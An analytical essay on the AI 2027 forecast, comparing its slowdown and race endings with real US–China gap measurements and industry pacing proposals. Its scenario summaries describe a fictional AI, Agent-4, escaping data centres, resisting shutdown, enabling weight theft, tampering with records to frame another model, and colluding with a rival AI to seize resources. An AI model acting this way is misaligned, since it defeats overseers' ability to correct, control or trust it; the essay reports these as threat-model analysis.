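Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubts that a slowdown would go so well. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), he finds the race ending far more realistic. He expects a country that stops and goes back to weaker models to be overtaken. If both countries paused, he thinks people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere and start again, and that both governments would cheat. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

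Harms also doubts that the committee would get to vote. Agent-4 could have read AI 2027 and learned that a committee might shut it down, so he expects it to escape from its data centres beforehand. He doesn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, either. He suggests that leaders who are used to managing people would tend to ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind.

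His point about leapfrogging is closer to the scenario than it sounds, since OpenBrain does lose its whole lead. The disagreement is over whether America could merge its companies quickly enough to recover. His point about escape is harder to answer. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 stays put because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it, but also lists several reasons why a misaligned AI might try to get out, and a longer lead would not help if it did.

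AI 2027 presents the race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending was written afterward by returning to the vote and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better choice, but it does not endorse many of the decisions in either ending and recommends neither as a roadmap.

Lifland (2026) has since become more explicit about how much time is needed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, gives the AI Futures Project's view that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AIs helping on the safety research. The American lead is much shorter than that. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes from discovering the problem to an aligned model in about three months, which is very lucky by the Project's current standards.

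### Slowing down outside the story

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Essentially the same argument wins the vote in the scenario's race ending.

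In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which likewise says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would keep export controls in place throughout, and he now supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).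 Anthropic considers a lead of 12 to 24 months possible, which would be about as long as the delay he wants. The Project would rather pause first and seek a deal with China during the pause. If that failed, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more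 than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests otherwise. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the delay is much milder than OpenBrain's slowdown, which takes the best model out of research altogether. Holding back Anthropic's capabilities by three days would also shorten its lead by only about three days. But the estimate does not count any security Anthropic gains over the six weeks, and a theft like that of Agent-2 could shorten its lead by far more.

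Anthropic's other experiment is closer to what the committee voted on. The company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

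If American companies alone waited, a 126-day delay would use up all of OpenBrain's two-month lead, but only a third to two-thirds of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei describes. The delay would still be much shorter than the year or two he hopes for.

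## Whether the gap is really this small, and whether one company leads

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the real size of that lead. AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. Estimates of the gap between real US and Chinese companies that year range from a couple of weeks to eight months, but the more careful ones are close to the scenario's figure.

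### Measuring the gap

The most systematic comparisons come from Epoch AI and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Both treat models like students sitting an exam. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, then works out how long ago American models had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. The UK's AI Security Institute makes a similar comparison for hacking skills, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted in July.

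Lower estimates of the gap tend to come from leaderboards or individual judgement. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares the scores of each country's top model and calls the gap "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a newer percentage from Bloomberg Intelligence and an estimate in months from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. Graylin's Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, gives the same number of months as Zhang.

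In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on two indices, one from Epoch AI and one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI, best models of each country | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, best models with downloadable weights against best closed ones | 4 months on average |
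| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | 2.7% |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | 2 to 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK institute, in Clark, hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
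| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Zhang, in China Daily | 2 to 3 months |

Comparisons that use a broad range of tests mostly put the gap between four and eight months, so six was a good forecast. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also guessed that the model was six months behind, and thought it was at least four. By contrast, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks K3 has overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

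### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with models released eight months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because developers can tune a model to tests they can see, intentionally or not, and because CAISI committed to its tests before it had any results.

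Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. Agent tasks and short programming problems carry 58% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 is good at both. It did much worse in joint British and American hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, the best American models took full control of the target software in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 never did.

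Popularity is an even weaker guide. Graylin points out that in April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. But the latest Chinese models cost about a tenth as much, so developers may be choosing them for the price.

The percentages are hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at about 155.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 161, a difference of 3.4%. But on the trend line for Chinese models, China would not reach 161 until March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out.

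Those eleven months are also an estimate of how long the rival will take to match what the front-runner has now, which is not what the scenario means by a lead. This forward estimate is more useful than the scenario's measure to a committee considering a pause, but it is less certain. scaling01 gives a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure, because AI 2027 counts leads by what companies have internally, while outsiders can test only the models they can access. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its first outside users. Adding those six weeks to Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's index gives a gap of about six to seven months, minus however long Moonshot had K3 before announcing it. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies might add another month.

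Chinese companies also look closest to the frontier on the day they release a model. Suppose a company releases one that is five months behind, then releases nothing for six months. Just before its next release, it is eleven months behind. Other Chinese companies release models in the meantime, so the national gap changes less than that, but some of the variation in the table is due to the timing of releases.

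### Whether the gap is growing

People who see China falling further behind are mostly talking about chips. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. His *AI and the American Dream* (2026) gives no figure for the gap between models. Anthropic also describes a widening gap in compute in its May paper, but puts American models "at least several months" ahead.

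Over the same period, the gap between models seems to have narrowed. The UK institute put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later at 4 to 7 months. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell from about 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), to 6% in June. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash brought it to 3% in September. Distillation and rented foreign data centres could explain how Chinese developers kept up with fewer chips of their own.

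The United States has now started to restrict both. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on November 26 that new rules on overseas data centres and stronger blocks on distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the lag could reach nine months. These are mostly warnings about 2027, and companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to sound alarmed. But if they are right, the real gap will grow during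 the same months in which a theft cuts it to two months in the scenario.

### Whether China has woken up

There is no public sign that China has merged its companies' research or started sending most new chips to one heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power station, the two big steps it takes in the scenario in mid-2026.

Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, says Chinese companies compete with each other "just to survive" and make their money in quite different ways. Z.AI sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI notes that it has announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, which would be odd if the state were about to merge it with other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

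The Chinese state steers the AI industry. It has pushed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and it requires companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200. Neither policy pools the companies' resources, and the approval requirement leaves Chinese developers with fewer good chips. A secret project is conceivable, but the one in the scenario uses almost half of the country's AI compute, which would be difficult to take unnoticed from companies that are serving customers.

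AI 2027 was about right on the size of the gap and has so far been wrong about China merging its AI companies. China can still merge them, which would be a reason to expect a smaller gap later. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the number of Chinese companies as a strength in itself, because the United States has three leading developers while China has dozens that take turns near the top. Having many companies makes China less dependent on any one of them, but it also divides a small supply of chips, and the scenario's authors think the chips matter more.

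### How Chinese readers met the scenario

AI 2027 says that China fully awakens in mid-2026, and one Chinese blogger joked that surely it had woken up ahead of schedule. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) includes the post among nine items from April 4 to 7, 2025, the first days after AI 2027 was published.

Four of the nine items left out the rivalry between the US and China, and a fifth mentioned it only briefly. The most prominent item, an article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, included a timeline with every reference to China removed. A Bilibili account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, ending before the part about racing China.

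The other four discussed the race fairly openly. A personal blog described the merger, the stolen weights and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but used a nickname for China. Another post could mention Taiwan and the theft because it presented the scenario as science fiction. A thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, with about 155,000 views, included many complaints that the authors were biased against China.

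The scenario's website remained accessible in China without special software. The study suggests watching for changes in censorship as a clue to how seriously Beijing takes the race. That might work over time, but nine items from four days can't show whether the writers censored themselves or followed instructions, and most had very small audiences.

### One American leader or several

AI 2027 places OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms objects that the real companies are much closer together and will probably stay that way, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. One of the scenario's authors replied that the race had turned out closer than expected, which was evidence against the scenario's single leader, but still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would be a couple of months ahead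 in a few years.

The evidence since then is mixed. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 finds OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year by July 2026 and OpenAI about 14, which would open up a real lead if it continued. Much of the difference comes from an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without that score, Anthropic's rate is 18 points a year.

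In early 2026, the AI Futures Project took up the question itself in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which replays 2027 with two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is still more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. The other big change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In a comment on the new story, Kokotajlo admits that one flaw of the original slowdown ending was that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

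Competition makes the companies sell powerful models earlier. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress responds by giving the Department of Energy access to the companies' best models. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train an aligned model, Elara-3. NeuroMorph and Elaris fall further behind OpenBrain as they do this.

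In September, OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4. Agent-4 uses its role in the company's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights and to cover up the theft. At the Chinese company DeepCent, it secretly allies with the company's own misaligned model. The following month, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 tampers with its records and makes Elara-3 look suspicious too. The White House still judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to turn it off.

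This decision is easier than the one in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's committee had to choose between Agent-4 and weaker models from the same company. Here the government has a nearly comparable model that a rival trained separately, and can also use that model as a source of evidence.

Turning Agent-4 off in America no longer gets rid of it. DeepCent has already learned enough from it to overtake the United States for the first time in November. Agent-4 then spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen governments start running it. The President moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which narrowly regains the lead in December. By then, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally control enough weapons to demand a deal, and they get three-quarters of the resources of outer space.

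Having more companies near the front makes both good and bad outcomes more likely, as a rough illustration shows. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, independently of the others. With one company, the chance of having an aligned model is 20%. With three, the chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

but the chance that at least one of the three is misaligned rises from 80% to 99%. Real companies use similar methods and would tend to fail together, which makes the benefit smaller.

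We can't tell from the new story how much of its outcome comes from the one-month lead, because it changes other things too. Alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027, and the government is more competent. The main author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the Project, and Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too hopeful. The extra pressure to race makes little difference in the story, but only because OpenBrain spent 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027 and had hardly anything to cut.

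### If the decisive years come later

Most of these comparisons assume that the critical period is close. In the new scenario, AI Futures Project still calls 2027 a top possibility for the arrival of superhuman AI, and expects events to unfold similarly if they begin in 2030 or 2035. In September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2029. He has since told Lawfare that a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, conveys the Project's policy advice. The scenario assumes that the government takes that advice, so the year in its title does not indicate when he expects such AI by default.

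The size of the lead depends more on the date than the plot does, which is why the authors make their concession about the 2030s. If enforcement of the chip controls stays weak, AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. If a lead of three to six months shrank steadily over those three years, only one to two months would remain in 2029. With strict enforcement, AI Futures Project expects a strong American lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond.

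By one estimate, strict enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars, which is little by industry standards but more than the responsible agency's $200 million annual budget. Epoch AI's low forecasts for Huawei suggest that China's own chips will take longer to matter than the authors feared in 2025. On that evidence, America would keep its lead with a date around 2029, but might still lose it with a date well into the 2030s.

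### Whether there is a finish line

Graylin doubts that any of these leads would be decisive. He sees AI as a continuous process with no threshold that makes a country all-powerful. He says rivals copy whatever works, and notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his view, America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting cheap, good-enough AI into factories, hospitals and phones.

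Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, yet considers a large lead very valuable. Its example is Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Graylin replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos at hacking. That is a good argument against a lasting lead for one American company, but a weaker one against an American lead over China, since Kimi K3 was still far behind at hacking in July, three months after Mythos Preview came out.

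*AI 2027* suggests that months could decide the outcome because it expects AI to speed up its own development. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that algorithms account for about half of progress, so AI researchers who made them ten times better would make AI about five times better overall, even with no new chips. Sceptics answer that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold those researchers back. If they are right, a six-month lead is worth about six months of ordinary progress, and Graylin's description fits. If Alexander is right, the two-month lead in August 2027 is worth about four years of algorithmic work, which is as long as the nuclear monopoly he cites.

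Even then, the leader has to turn better AI into power over its rival. Graylin says that the American military can take more than twelve months to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months could end before the military had used it. The delay matters less for AI research and hacking, which are OpenBrain's first uses of its lead, and OpenBrain needs no outside approval to use a new model in its own research. But the one-month scenario gives some support to Graylin's larger point. When the United States regains its lead there, it has the strongest AI in the world but still chooses to negotiate, because the weaker side can do too much damage.
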